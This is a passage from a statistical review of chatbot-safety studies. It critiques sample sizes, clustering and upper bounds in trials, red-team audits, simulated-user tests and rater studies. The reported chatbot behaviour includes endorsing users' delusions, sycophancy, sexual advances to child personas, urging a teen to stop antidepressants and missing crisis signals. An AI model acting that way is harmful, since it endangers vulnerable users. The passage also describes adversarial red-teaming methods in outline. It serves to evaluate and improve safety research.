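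Kirk and colleagues tried a random intercept for conversations, found an ICC below 0.01 and left the intercept out of the final equations, although the main text still describes it as included. The reported figures imply that the analysis covered roughly 2,500 real conversations, with fewer than three usable rounds each. The low ICC therefore means that conversation intercepts explained almost nothing once the model included the previous scores. It is poor evidence that messages from the same conversation are no more alike than messages from different conversations.

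The bias can also affect estimates of how the user and the model influence each other. Suppose neither influences the other, but both scores reflect a shared conversation level, such as how emotional the topic is, plus independent noise. If the shared level accounts for half of the variance in each score, regressing the user's score on both previous scores gives a coefficient of 0.33 for the model's previous score. If it accounted for only 6%, the coefficient would be about 0.057, the same as the published effect of the model's sycophancy on the user's.

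One remedy is to treat the first round's scores as outcomes too, so that a high starting score can count as evidence that the conversation's level is high. This requires enough rounds to tell a stable level from slow carry-over from one round to the next, and three or four rounds are very few for that.

PRISM-X's design allows a better test. Within a session, each participant sent the same opening message to all four models and then replied to each separately. Comparing the four follow-up messages would hold the person, the topic and the opening constant. Participants could see all four panels, so a reply from one model might affect what they wrote to another, but this would probably make a true effect look smaller.

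The paper already includes a cruder version of this comparison. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy than the other two, yet neither users' sycophancy nor their relationship-seeking differed significantly between models. These null results are consistent with the cross-lagged estimates, because a coefficient of 0.057 predicts a difference of only about 0.03 points. They also suggest that any influence these models had on how users wrote was small, at least within a few minutes.

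### Mutual amplification in the logs of harmed users

PRISM-X studied short conversations with paid volunteers. Mehta and colleagues looked for a feedback loop in 390,447 messages from the 19 people who reported psychological harm. Here the outcome is whether a message endorses a delusion. The log odds that user j's next message does so are

α_j + β_CH,j × z_CH + β_HH,j × z_HH.

z_CH is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z_HH is that of the user's own. A matching equation for the chatbot contains the influence of the user (HC) and of the chatbot on itself (CC). Each z changes from turn to turn according to

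zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ),

where uₜ counts the new delusional messages from the source. Influence therefore builds up when such messages come close together, and otherwise fades at a rate λ, with a half-life of ln 2/λ turns. The four λ values are common to all participants. Each participant has their own α and β values, so the model has random slopes as well as random intercepts.

The published estimates give a half-life for each path. They also imply how much a single delusional message affects the next message along that path, and its total effect on all later messages. The last two columns are for a participant with average coefficients.

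| Path | Mean β | Half-life (turns) | Odds ratio for the next message | Summed effect on log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User → chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot → user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot → itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| User → self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. Their model does show a difference in half-lives, but both are shorter than one turn. Three turns after a chatbot sends a delusional message, that message raises the odds that the user endorses a delusion by only about 10%.

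Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's influence on the user (0.38 on the log-odds scale) is larger than the user's influence on the chatbot (0.24), mainly because chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages (59,822 compared with 27,677). Per message, however, the user's total effect on the chatbot is larger than the chatbot's on the user. The chatbot's influence on itself is the strongest on average, at 1.09. The team therefore suggests testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

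To test for a two-way loop, the team removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model. The fit became much worse, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom. This shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's in these logs. But the statistic grows with the number of messages, even if they all come from the same 19 people. If every log were ten times as long and had the same patterns, the statistic would be about ten times as large.

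The interval for the mean chatbot-to-user coefficient, 0.88 to 1.61, is more informative about people because it reflects how much the participants differ. With 19 participants, it is narrow enough to make an average of zero implausible among similar users, if the model is right. The data are less informative about how much people vary. The estimated standard deviation between participants is 0.62, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.91, and Mehta and colleagues warn against relying on this estimate. They would need many more participants to find out whether some kinds of people are more easily influenced than others.

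The model also has no term for the conversation. Someone may discuss a sentient chatbot in one thread and recipes in another. Delusional messages from both parties would then cluster in the first thread, which could appear in the model's estimates as influence. Even an intercept for each conversation would not be enough when a long thread changes subject several times. The labels may add to the problem because the classifier's input included the three messages before the one being labelled. If a delusional reply makes the classifier more likely to mislabel the user's next message as an endorsement, the error will look like influence from chatbot to user. About a third of the user messages it flagged in the validation sample were false positives.

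Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction over time does not prove causation, and that an experiment to induce delusions would be unethical. Simulations avoid the ethical problem. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's sycophancy in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They found that even perfectly rational simulated users became confident in falsehoods more often when the chatbot was more sycophantic. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but does not measure how strong it is in real people.

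### Random assignment in the OpenAI and MIT trial

Researchers can ethically assign people at random to different ordinary chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of this kind, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The outcomes included loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

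The participants sent over 300,000 messages, but the trial has 981 units for causal claims because it assigned each person, rather than each message, to a form of chatbot. With 327 people per form, the margin of error for a difference between two forms is about ±0.15 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores could reduce this margin.

The person is also the unit of analysis for outcomes measured in messages, such as how often users express affection for the chatbot. Each person sent about 300 messages, so even at an ICC of 0.05, ignoring clustering would shrink the standard errors to about a quarter of their correct size.

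In a mixed-effects model of the weekly scores, with an intercept for each participant, the randomly assigned condition had no significant effect. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but every condition involved a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have become less lonely without one.

Participants who used the chatbot longer each day tended to end the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. Fang and colleagues wrote that extended daily use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". But participants chose how long to use it, and Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues object in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* that people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more. They add that average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and that even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

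Random assignment makes the nine groups similar at the start, but it does not make heavy and light users within a group similar, so comparing them can still mislead. Adjusting for usage can also bias the comparison between groups. If an engaging voice leads people with little interest in chatbots to talk for ten minutes a day, the ten-minute users in the voice group will be less interested in chatbots, on average, than those in the text group.

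Analysing the change in each person's loneliness instead of the final score would help less than Ophir and colleagues imply, because the original regression already adjusts for initial loneliness. Its coefficient for initial loneliness is 0.877, while a change score fixes that coefficient at 1. If heavy users started out two points lonelier, the switch would make them look less lonely by 2 × (1 − 0.877), or about 0.25 points. Some of that difference would come from the tendency of people with extreme scores to move towards the average. Neither method can account for a breakup in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and more eager to chat.

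Although this study has the clearest unit of assignment in the field, one of its usage regressions may also overstate its precision. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the regression's table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom. Five rows per person would make 4,905 rows, which would leave 4,896 degrees of freedom in a regression with nine coefficients. If the analysis repeated each person's final score in five rows and treated the rows as independent, an error called pseudoreplication, its standard errors would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Correcting them would raise a p-value of 0.012 to about 0.26.

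The companion study by Phang and colleagues has much more data on usage, with over 3 million conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. The extra data cannot show whether heavy use harms people, because those users also chose how much to use the chatbot.

Following people for longer can help establish whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the significant path ran from feeling less connected to using chatbots more, so the answer may depend on the questionnaire. To estimate the effect of usage directly, researchers would have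 to randomise it, for example by giving some participants a daily time limit. They would then compare everyone assigned a limit with everyone assigned none, whether or not participants kept to the limit.

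## Harm audits with test accounts and simulated users

Auditors pose as vulnerable users, such as children or people with psychosis, because it would be unethical to give real users like these a risky chatbot to see what happens. They type the messages themselves or have a language model write them. They choose who the user is and what the user asks for, so the harm rates they report depend on those choices.

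### Fifty hours on Character.AI

In September 2025, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, an audit of Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. According to the audit, adult researchers opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and picked ten characters to suit each child. In about 50 hours of conversation with these 50 characters, they logged 669 harmful interactions, roughly one every five minutes.

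Each chatbot reply counts as one "interaction", even if it contains several harmful sentences. The researchers put 296 of the replies under grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 under emotional manipulation and addiction, 98 under violence and harm to self or others, 58 under mental health risks and 44 under racism and hate speech. The harms in these categories vary widely in severity. One chatbot urged a 13-year-old persona to stop taking her antidepressants, but the list of harms also includes excessive praise and asking for more time together.

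Over 50 hours, the average is one harmful reply every 4.5 minutes, or 13.4 per hour. The American television programme 60 Minutes gave the count as 600, which would average exactly one every five minutes. It also named two researchers who had posed as children. ParentsTogether Action describes the team as staff and contract researchers but does not say how many there were.

The researchers tested some characters for longer than others. They first talked to each one for 15 minutes, which took 12.5 hours. They then dropped 24 characters and held longer conversations with the 26 that had offered ideas of their own, asked questions and engaged with the user's topics. They therefore selected characters for being talkative, not for being harmful. If testing took exactly 50 hours in total, the follow-up conversations took three quarters of that time, or almost an hour and a half per character.

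### What a rate per hour leaves open

A rate per hour of testing combines the speed of the conversation with the behaviour of the chatbot:

harmful replies per hour = replies per hour × share of replies that are harmful.

If the chatbots replied once a minute, 13.4 harmful replies per hour would be 22% of all replies. At three replies a minute, they would be 7%. A tester who types faster will log more harmful replies per hour from the same chatbot. ParentsTogether Action does not report the total number of replies, but it has posted the conversations online as *AI Character Conversation Transcripts*, so other researchers could count the replies.

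The hourly rate also does not give the share of conversations that contain harm. If harmful replies arrived at random and at a steady pace, 96% of 15-minute conversations would contain at least one (1 − e^(−13.4/4)). But a character that has started a romantic scene may send one harmful reply after another. All 669 harmful replies could have come from 20 conversations with about 33 each, which would be at most about a quarter of the conversations, since the researchers held at least 76. The 50 opening conversations all had the same length, so publishing the share of them with a harmful reply would have been informative.

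Treating the 669 replies as independent events would give a 95% margin of about ±1 per hour. The true margin depends on how much the characters' rates differ. Suppose the rates have a standard deviation as large as their mean, which is plausible if some characters flirt constantly and others never do. Because the characters were tested for unequal numbers of hours, the 50 provide about as much information as 33 tested equally, and the margin grows to ±4.6 per hour. The headline figure would then be one harmful reply every three to seven minutes. This range applies only to similar characters tested by the same people. Replies are also clustered by tester, since each tester steers conversations differently, and a handful of testers is too few to measure how much that matters.

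The audit also cannot support comparisons between the invented children. Each had a separate set of ten characters, so if the 12-year-old received more sexual messages than the 15-year-old, the cause could be her age or the characters the researchers chose for her.

More testing hours could not show what share of children on the app come to harm, because no children took part. A real child's exposure depends on which characters they pick, what they bring up and how long they stay, but in some of the audit's conversations the researchers raised sensitive topics to see how the chatbot would respond. The audit also measured only the chatbot's replies, and a harmful reply may not harm the child who reads it.

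The audit establishes that Character.AI's safeguards for minors failed repeatedly. Adult characters made sexual advances to accounts registered to children, after the tester had also stated the child's age in the chat. Showing that this happens does not require a random sample, as with the 19 chat logs involving delusions. A claim about characters in general would require knowing how many characters sent at least one harmful reply, which ParentsTogether Action does not report.

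Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, told Mashable that nobody had consulted the company about the findings before publication, so it could not comment on the test design. He said it was reviewing the report and would adjust its controls if appropriate. A spokesperson called the word "grooming" a "harmful misnomer" because the exchanges are not between two humans. This objection concerns the label on 296 replies and does not change their number. Even without that category, the researchers logged one harmful reply every eight minutes. National Parents Union's *NPU Statement on Character.AI’s Move to Bar Children Under 18* (2025), dated 29 October, responds to the company's decision to restrict access for minors, so the audit describes the app before that change.

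### SIM-VAIL's simulated users

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, replaced the human testers with a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 7 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health (*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*). Their method, SIM-VAIL, uses 30 user profiles, each pairing one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six intents, such as seeking reassurance, wanting a belief confirmed or asking for help with a risky plan.

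Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three separate conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations and 6,329 turns. It was told to stay in character and try to provoke a clinically relevant failure. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had provoked one, or after ten turns. Language models then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful), for each conversation as a whole and for each turn on its own.

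Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest and Grok 4 highest. The chatbots' behaviour was much less concerning with a psychologically healthy simulated user who had the same six intents.

### Repeats, profiles and chatbots

The team analysed the conversation scores with a linear model that has a separate mean for each of the 270 combinations of vulnerability, intent and chatbot. The only remaining variation is between the three repeats of each combination, which leaves 810 − 270 = 540 residual degrees of freedom. The F tests compare the variation due to a factor, such as vulnerability, with this remaining variation, so they show whether a difference would probably recur if the team reran the same 30 prompts on the same nine chatbots.

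This claim is narrower than one about vulnerable users in general. Repeats of the same profile and chatbot combination had an ICC of 0.75, so with three repeats the design effect is 2.5. For an average over similar combinations, the 810 conversations provide about as much information as 324 independent ones. They provide less for an average over new profiles or new chatbots, because each profile appears in 27 conversations and each chatbot in 90.

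Readers can use the published F values to test broader claims. Because every combination has the same number of repeats, dividing a factor's F by the F of its interaction with another factor gives a test that treats the second factor's levels as a random sample. For example, if psychosis scores higher than depression on average, the test compares that difference with how much it varies from one intent to the next.

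| Factor | Generalising to | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reruns of the same simulations | 105.7 | < 0.001 |
| Vulnerability | Other chatbots | 22.7 | < 0.001 |
| Vulnerability | Other intents | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Intent | Reruns of the same simulations | 26.7 | < 0.001 |
| Intent | Other chatbots | 11.5 | < 0.001 |
| Intent | Other vulnerabilities | 1.5 | 0.22 |

The differences between vulnerabilities persist in every row. But the average ranking of intents might be quite different with another five vulnerabilities, so a developer should not conclude that users who romanticise their symptoms are the riskiest group whatever their condition. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose their five vulnerabilities deliberately, so their narrower tests are legitimate, and they stress that the effect of an intent depends on who the user is.

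The claim that newer chatbots are safer has even less replication. It rests on four pairs of models, each from a different family, and in the Grok pair the newer model was no safer than the older one. If the newer and older models were equally likely to be safer, the newer one would be safer in at least three of the four pairs 31% of the time.

Each profile also has only one prompt, and a single language model wrote all the users' messages in the main study. As a check, the team re-audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both the simulated user and the judge. Its average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, below the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the original audit. This is reassuring, but a fair comparison would also use GPT-5 to audit the other chatbots.

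The *Peer Review File* shows that the team corrected its main tests before publication. The revised manuscript reported F(4, 810) = 158.58 for vulnerability, while the final paper has F(4, 540) = 105.72. The F values for intent and chatbot also fell by a third, as they would if the analysis had first divided the leftover variation by all 810 conversations and then by the correct 540. None of the three reviewers' comments mention the degrees of freedom. The second reviewer objected to treating scores from 1 to 10 as continuous, and the team showed that ordinal models, which use only the order of the scores, led to the same conclusions.

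### The rise over turns

Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The judge saw each exchange separately, so it could not have raised a score because the earlier turns looked bad. The team analyzed this trend using a mixed-effects model with random intercepts for the conversation and for the combination of profile and chatbot.

The model has no random slopes, although conversations escalated at very different speeds. The team sorted them into four patterns, including one with almost no rise and one in which scores rose and then fell. As in the persona-drift experiment, leaving out the random slope makes the standard errors too small. The average rise would still be significant unless its standard error were more than 11 times as large. The differences in steepness between intents are less certain.

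The reported tests also have 7,289 residual degrees of freedom, although the dataset contains only 6,329 turns. Ten rows per conversation would make 8,100. To classify the trajectories, the team padded conversations that ended early by repeating their last score. If the turn model used the padded data, 22% of its rows are copies. But the team also continued the early-stopped conversations to ten real turns, so the extra rows could have come from those turns instead.

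The second reviewer worried about this padding, and the stopping rule makes the worry more serious. Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of failing on every turn, and a failure scores 8 while anything else scores 2. If each conversation stops at the first failure and the padding repeats that score up to turn ten, the average rises from 3.2 at the first turn to 7.4 at the last, although the chatbot's behaviour never changes.

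Continuing the conversations tests whether the build-up is real. In this example, the average would fall from 8 back to 3.2 as soon as the conversation resumed. When Weilnhammer and colleagues continued theirs, the scores changed only modestly from the last original turn, and the conversation-level scores rose by 0.23 points on average. Most of the build-up therefore seems to be real, at least over ten turns with a user who keeps pushing. The reviewer pointed out that some users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, and these conversations provide little evidence about exchanges that long.

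At the same reviewer's suggestion, the team also tested whether the messages influence one another. They took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7, replaced that reply with a calmer one and continued both versions, so each conversation served as its own control. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower on average in the calmer version, and the gap was still 0.42 points after five turns. The simulated user still had instructions to provoke a failure, however, and the team warns that its messages are hard to interpret. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's replies affect its own later replies, but weaker evidence about how people would react.

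More lifelike simulated users would not fully solve this problem. In SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated most of the simulated messages as plausible or genuine. In a test of *SimAI* (2026), a newer system, 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated SimAI's as the most authentic on average. Such ratings show that someone could have written the messages, but they don't measure how often people write messages like them. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor", which is reasonable if it means that other failures remain to be found. The results are not a minimum failure rate for ordinary conversations, because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail.

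### 20,000 real sessions

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI. The team randomly sampled 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. They counted by session and did not report the number of users.

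Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier displays a banner with crisis contacts when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. A session counts as a failure if it contains such a risk and neither safeguard responds. To find failures, the team used a language model to flag possible cases, and clinicians reviewed those the classifier had not detected. The clinicians confirmed a risk in 80 cases. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three were failures, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent.

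| Sessions in the denominator | Number | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed risk that the classifier had missed | 80 | 3.8% |
| Flagged by the language model | 800 | 0.38% |
| All sampled sessions | 20,000 | 0.015% |

The first rate measures how well the chatbot backs up the classifier. It is based on only three failures, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 10.6%. The last rate measures how often a failure occurs in the app's traffic. The 0.38% in the abstract is harder to use, because the flagged sessions include 264 in which clinicians found no risk. A language model that flagged more harmless sessions would lower this rate without making anyone safer.

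A different unit of analysis would also change what counts as a failure. In one of the three cases, the chatbot recommended a crisis line two sessions later. In another, the user had received crisis resources seven days earlier and received them again three days afterwards. Neither case is a failure if the question is whether a user at risk ever learns where to get help.

The three failures are only those that the language model flagged. To look for others, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen sessions without seeing the automated labels, and found no failures. If the true failure rate were p and the sessions were independent, the chance of seeing none in n sessions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance is

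p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

an approximation known as the rule of three. For 600 sessions the upper bound is 0.50%.

This bound is for all sessions, and only six of the 600 contained any sign of suicide or self-harm. The sample for estimating how often Ash fails a user who mentions self-harm is therefore six sessions. Zero failures in six gives an upper bound of 39%, or more if several of those sessions came from one person. The 80 confirmed cases are more informative, but they exclude any risk that the language model overlooked. Both the language model and the chatbot could miss veiled language, so failures may be more common among the overlooked sessions.

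### Why simulated and real rates differ

The team also ran published benchmarks. On 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave harmful responses 6.2% of the time, and six general-purpose models did so 18% to 52% of the time. Much of the gap between Ash's 6.2% and the 0.015% found in real sessions comes from the denominators, because every benchmark prompt is risky but only about 1% of real sessions touched on suicide or self-harm. If Ash failed in 6.2% of those, 20,000 sessions would contain about 12 failures, compared with the three the team found.

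The remaining difference has several possible causes. The benchmark counts harmful content, while the study of real sessions counts missing crisis resources. The benchmark also tested Ash's language model without the classifier and the banner. Stamatis and colleagues are probably right to suggest that benchmarks may misestimate real-world safety, but these two figures cannot show by how much. SIM-VAIL's scores are even further from a real-world rate because every user in its main experiment is vulnerable and adversarial.

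The benchmark comparisons also have a clustering problem. The team repeated each prompt 100 times and used tests that treat every response as independent. In one comparison, GPT-5.1 directly answered the six riskiest questions about suicide 13.67% of the time, a rate that differed from Ash's with p < 0.001. Almost all of the difference comes from a single question, which GPT-5.1 answered directly 81 times out of 100. A t test with the six questions as the units of analysis gives p ≈ 0.36.

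### Upper bounds when prompts share templates

Red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, commonly find zero failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how high the failure rate could still be after such a result. Zero failures in 520 independent prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174. But benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. With 25 prompts per template and an ICC (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of prompts.

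That reduces the 520 prompts to an effective sample size of 153, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 1.9%, more than three times the original. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each template's failure rate from a beta distribution.

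The beta-binomial bound is simple to calculate when there are no failures. If the overall failure rate is p and a template's first j prompts have all been safe, the chance that the next one fails is

p × (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + jρ).

At ρ = 0.1, the first prompt from a template counts in full, the tenth counts for half and the 25th for 27%. Together, the 25 prompts count as about 12.3 independent ones, compared with 7.4 using the design effect. The table applies each method to 520 prompts and to 2,100, the size of the largest benchmark Kaur reviewed, assuming 25 prompts per template.

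| Method | Upper bound, 520 prompts | Upper bound, 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 0.57% | 0.14% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.29% |
| Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.48% |
| All prompts from a template behave alike (ρ = 1) | 13% | 3.5% |

With this ICC, the rough correction makes the bound too large, but ignoring the templates makes it half as large as it should be. The choice of ρ matters most, but ρ cannot be estimated when every response is safe, because the data then contain no variation. An evaluator would have to take ρ from an earlier model that sometimes failed, or report the bound for a range of ρ values.

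When testers adapt each message to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial, regardless of the number of messages. By this rule, SIM-VAIL has 90 trials per chatbot. If a chatbot had no failures in 90 independent conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.3%. If the three repeats of each profile always had the same outcome, there would be only 30 independent trials and the bound would be 9.5%.

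A clean result also means little if the test would have missed an unsafe model. Kaur therefore recommends trying the same procedure on a model known to have the problem. If a procedure provokes a failure in 90% of attempts on unsafe models and 10% of attempts on acceptable ones, a single clean attempt lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the rate for acceptable models is 85% instead, the factor is only 1.5.

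All of these bounds apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking test prompts to real use, a test with zero failures puts no limit on the failure rate among real users. She compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The 600 Ash sessions were sampled at random from real use, so their bound applies to real sessions, but only for users who had agreed to share their data.

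## Human and automated raters as a second source of clustering

Every harm rate discussed so far depends on labels from human or language-model raters. Some raters are stricter than others, so labels from one rater tend to resemble each other, just as messages from one user do.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, made early use of a mixed-effects model to separate differences between raters from differences between conversations in chatbot safety data. The data came from 1,340 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For each conversation, raters in the United States and India answered up to 25 questions about harms, such as bias and misinformation, in the chatbot's last message. The team recorded a rater's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "unsafe", as unsure if any was "unsure" and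 none was "unsafe", and as safe otherwise.

The 2023 version reports 252 raters and 101,286 ratings, where a rating is one rater's verdict on one conversation. The 2024 version, *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues), analyses the same ratings but gives no total for raters. The demographic table in both versions adds up to between 253 and 256 people, depending on the characteristic, but 252 matches the recruitment figures. The three phases of data collection had 96, 96 and 104 raters, which comes to 252 after subtracting the 13 people who took part in both of the first two phases and the 31 whom the team excluded as unreliable.

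### Ratings crossed by rater and conversation

In the third phase, all 104 raters judged the same 350 conversations, so raters and conversations are crossed. In one, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters but only 36% of the White raters. A different mix of raters could have reversed the majority verdict.

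For rater i and conversation j, the model assumes a hidden score

yᵢⱼ = βXᵢ + aᵢ + cⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Xᵢ contains the rater's race or ethnicity, gender, age and education, and the phase of data collection. The random intercept aᵢ is the rater's strictness, cⱼ is how unsafe the conversation seems to raters in general, and eᵢⱼ is noise with a standard normal distribution. The verdict is safe if the score is below a threshold θ₁, unsafe if it is above a higher threshold θ₂, and unsure in between. The probability of an unsafe verdict is therefore Φ(βXᵢ + aᵢ + cⱼ − θ₂), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

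The team fitted this as a Bayesian model. The analyst gives each unknown a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data, and the software combines the priors with the data. Priors keep estimates for small groups from becoming absurdly large, but they can't make up for a lack of raters. For East Asian nonbinary people, the published interval runs from about −3.2 to 3.2, which seems to reflect only the prior, since the study had only one nonbinary rater.

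In a model without demographics, the raters' intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.85 and the conversations' intercepts 0.89, after converting the exponentiated figures in the 2023 appendix. Raters thus account for about 28% of the variance in the hidden score, conversations for 32% and noise for the remaining 40%. With R raters, C conversations and N ratings spread evenly among them, the average score has variance

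0.85²/R + 0.89²/C + 1/N.

For this dataset, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 730, less than 1% of the number of ratings. Most of the uncertainty comes from the raters, so spreading the same number of ratings over twice as many raters would raise the effective sample size to about 1,240, while using twice as many conversations would raise it only to about 800. This supports Homan and colleagues' advice to have each rater judge fewer conversations and to recruit more raters when money is short.

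### Demographic differences in safety ratings

The team found that race and gender interact. The table applies the model's published coefficients to an average first-phase conversation rated by college-educated people of average age and strictness.

| Probability of an unsafe verdict | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 12% |
| East Asian | 9% | 3% |
| South Asian | 13% | 33% |

The interaction is clearer for East Asian women (−0.78 on the hidden scale, with a 95% interval from −1.46 to −0.13) than for South Asian women (0.50, from −0.07 to 1.08). The 2023 version describes East Asian women as 53.5% less likely than White men to give an unsafe verdict, but that figure comes from exponentiating the interaction coefficient, which does not give a ratio of probabilities in this kind of model.

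Raters within a demographic group also differ a lot. Even with all the demographic predictors included, the raters' intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.81. Two raters with the same demographic profile therefore differ by about 0.9 on average, which is more than the estimated gap of 0.6 between East Asian women and White men.

Both versions are inconsistent about age. According to one sentence, older raters gave fewer safe ratings, but according to the discussion, younger raters gave more unsafe ones. The negative coefficient for age supports the discussion's claim.

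An expert had rated the degree of harm in 656 of the conversations on a four-step scale from benign to extreme. Raters were more likely to judge a conversation unsafe when the harm was greater, and the increase was steepest among Indigenous raters. Their estimated probability of an unsafe verdict rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. The abstract also describes South Asian raters as particularly sensitive to harm, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

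The team's final model gives each rater a random slope for degree of harm, which suits a claim about how groups respond to harm. Adding the slope widened the interval for Indigenous raters by about a quarter, though it still excludes zero. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters. The team also reports that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to find content unsafe, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.7. This estimate depends on only some of those ten people, and more conversations would hardly improve it.

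None of the reported models lets the effect of race vary by conversation. The disagreement about the lynching tree, which motivates both versions of the paper, would therefore mostly count as noise.

### Repeated ratings by one model

Language models now do much of the labelling in this field. They don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers sometimes ask a model several times and take the majority answer. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much the extra answers help. Seven open-weight models judged whether responses to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, with ten ratings per response and three versions of the prompt. The responses came from VerifyBench, a benchmark with human labels.

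Each response is a cluster here, and the ICC measures how similar a model's ratings of the same response are. Zhang and Martinez calculated it separately for correct and incorrect responses, so a high value means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. On the main part of the benchmark, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. They found that ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, which agrees with the formula N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.93) = 1.07 and 10/(1 + 9 × 0.503) = 1.81.

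The table applies the formula to three of the models under the benchmark's standard prompt.

| Model | ICC | Worth of 3 ratings | Worth of 10 ratings | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

A simulation in the same paper shows how correlation between ratings of the same item affects a majority vote. The true rate is 30%, and the judge wrongly accepts 15% of negative items and wrongly rejects 10% of positive ones. A single rating per item gives an expected rate of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 37.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. If the ten ratings of an item are independent, a majority vote removes almost all of this bias. At an ICC of 0.5, 6.6 points of bias remain, and at 0.9 the vote is no better than a single rating.

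Unanimity can also bias statistical models that estimate a judge's error rates without human labels. A model that treats ten identical answers as independent will estimate that the judge almost never errs. Zhang and Martinez found that the 95% intervals from such a model missed the true rate of wrong acceptances in all 42 settings they tested. Adding a parameter for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the main part of the benchmark. They warn that their ICCs may not apply to other tasks or to proprietary models.

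### Panels of different models

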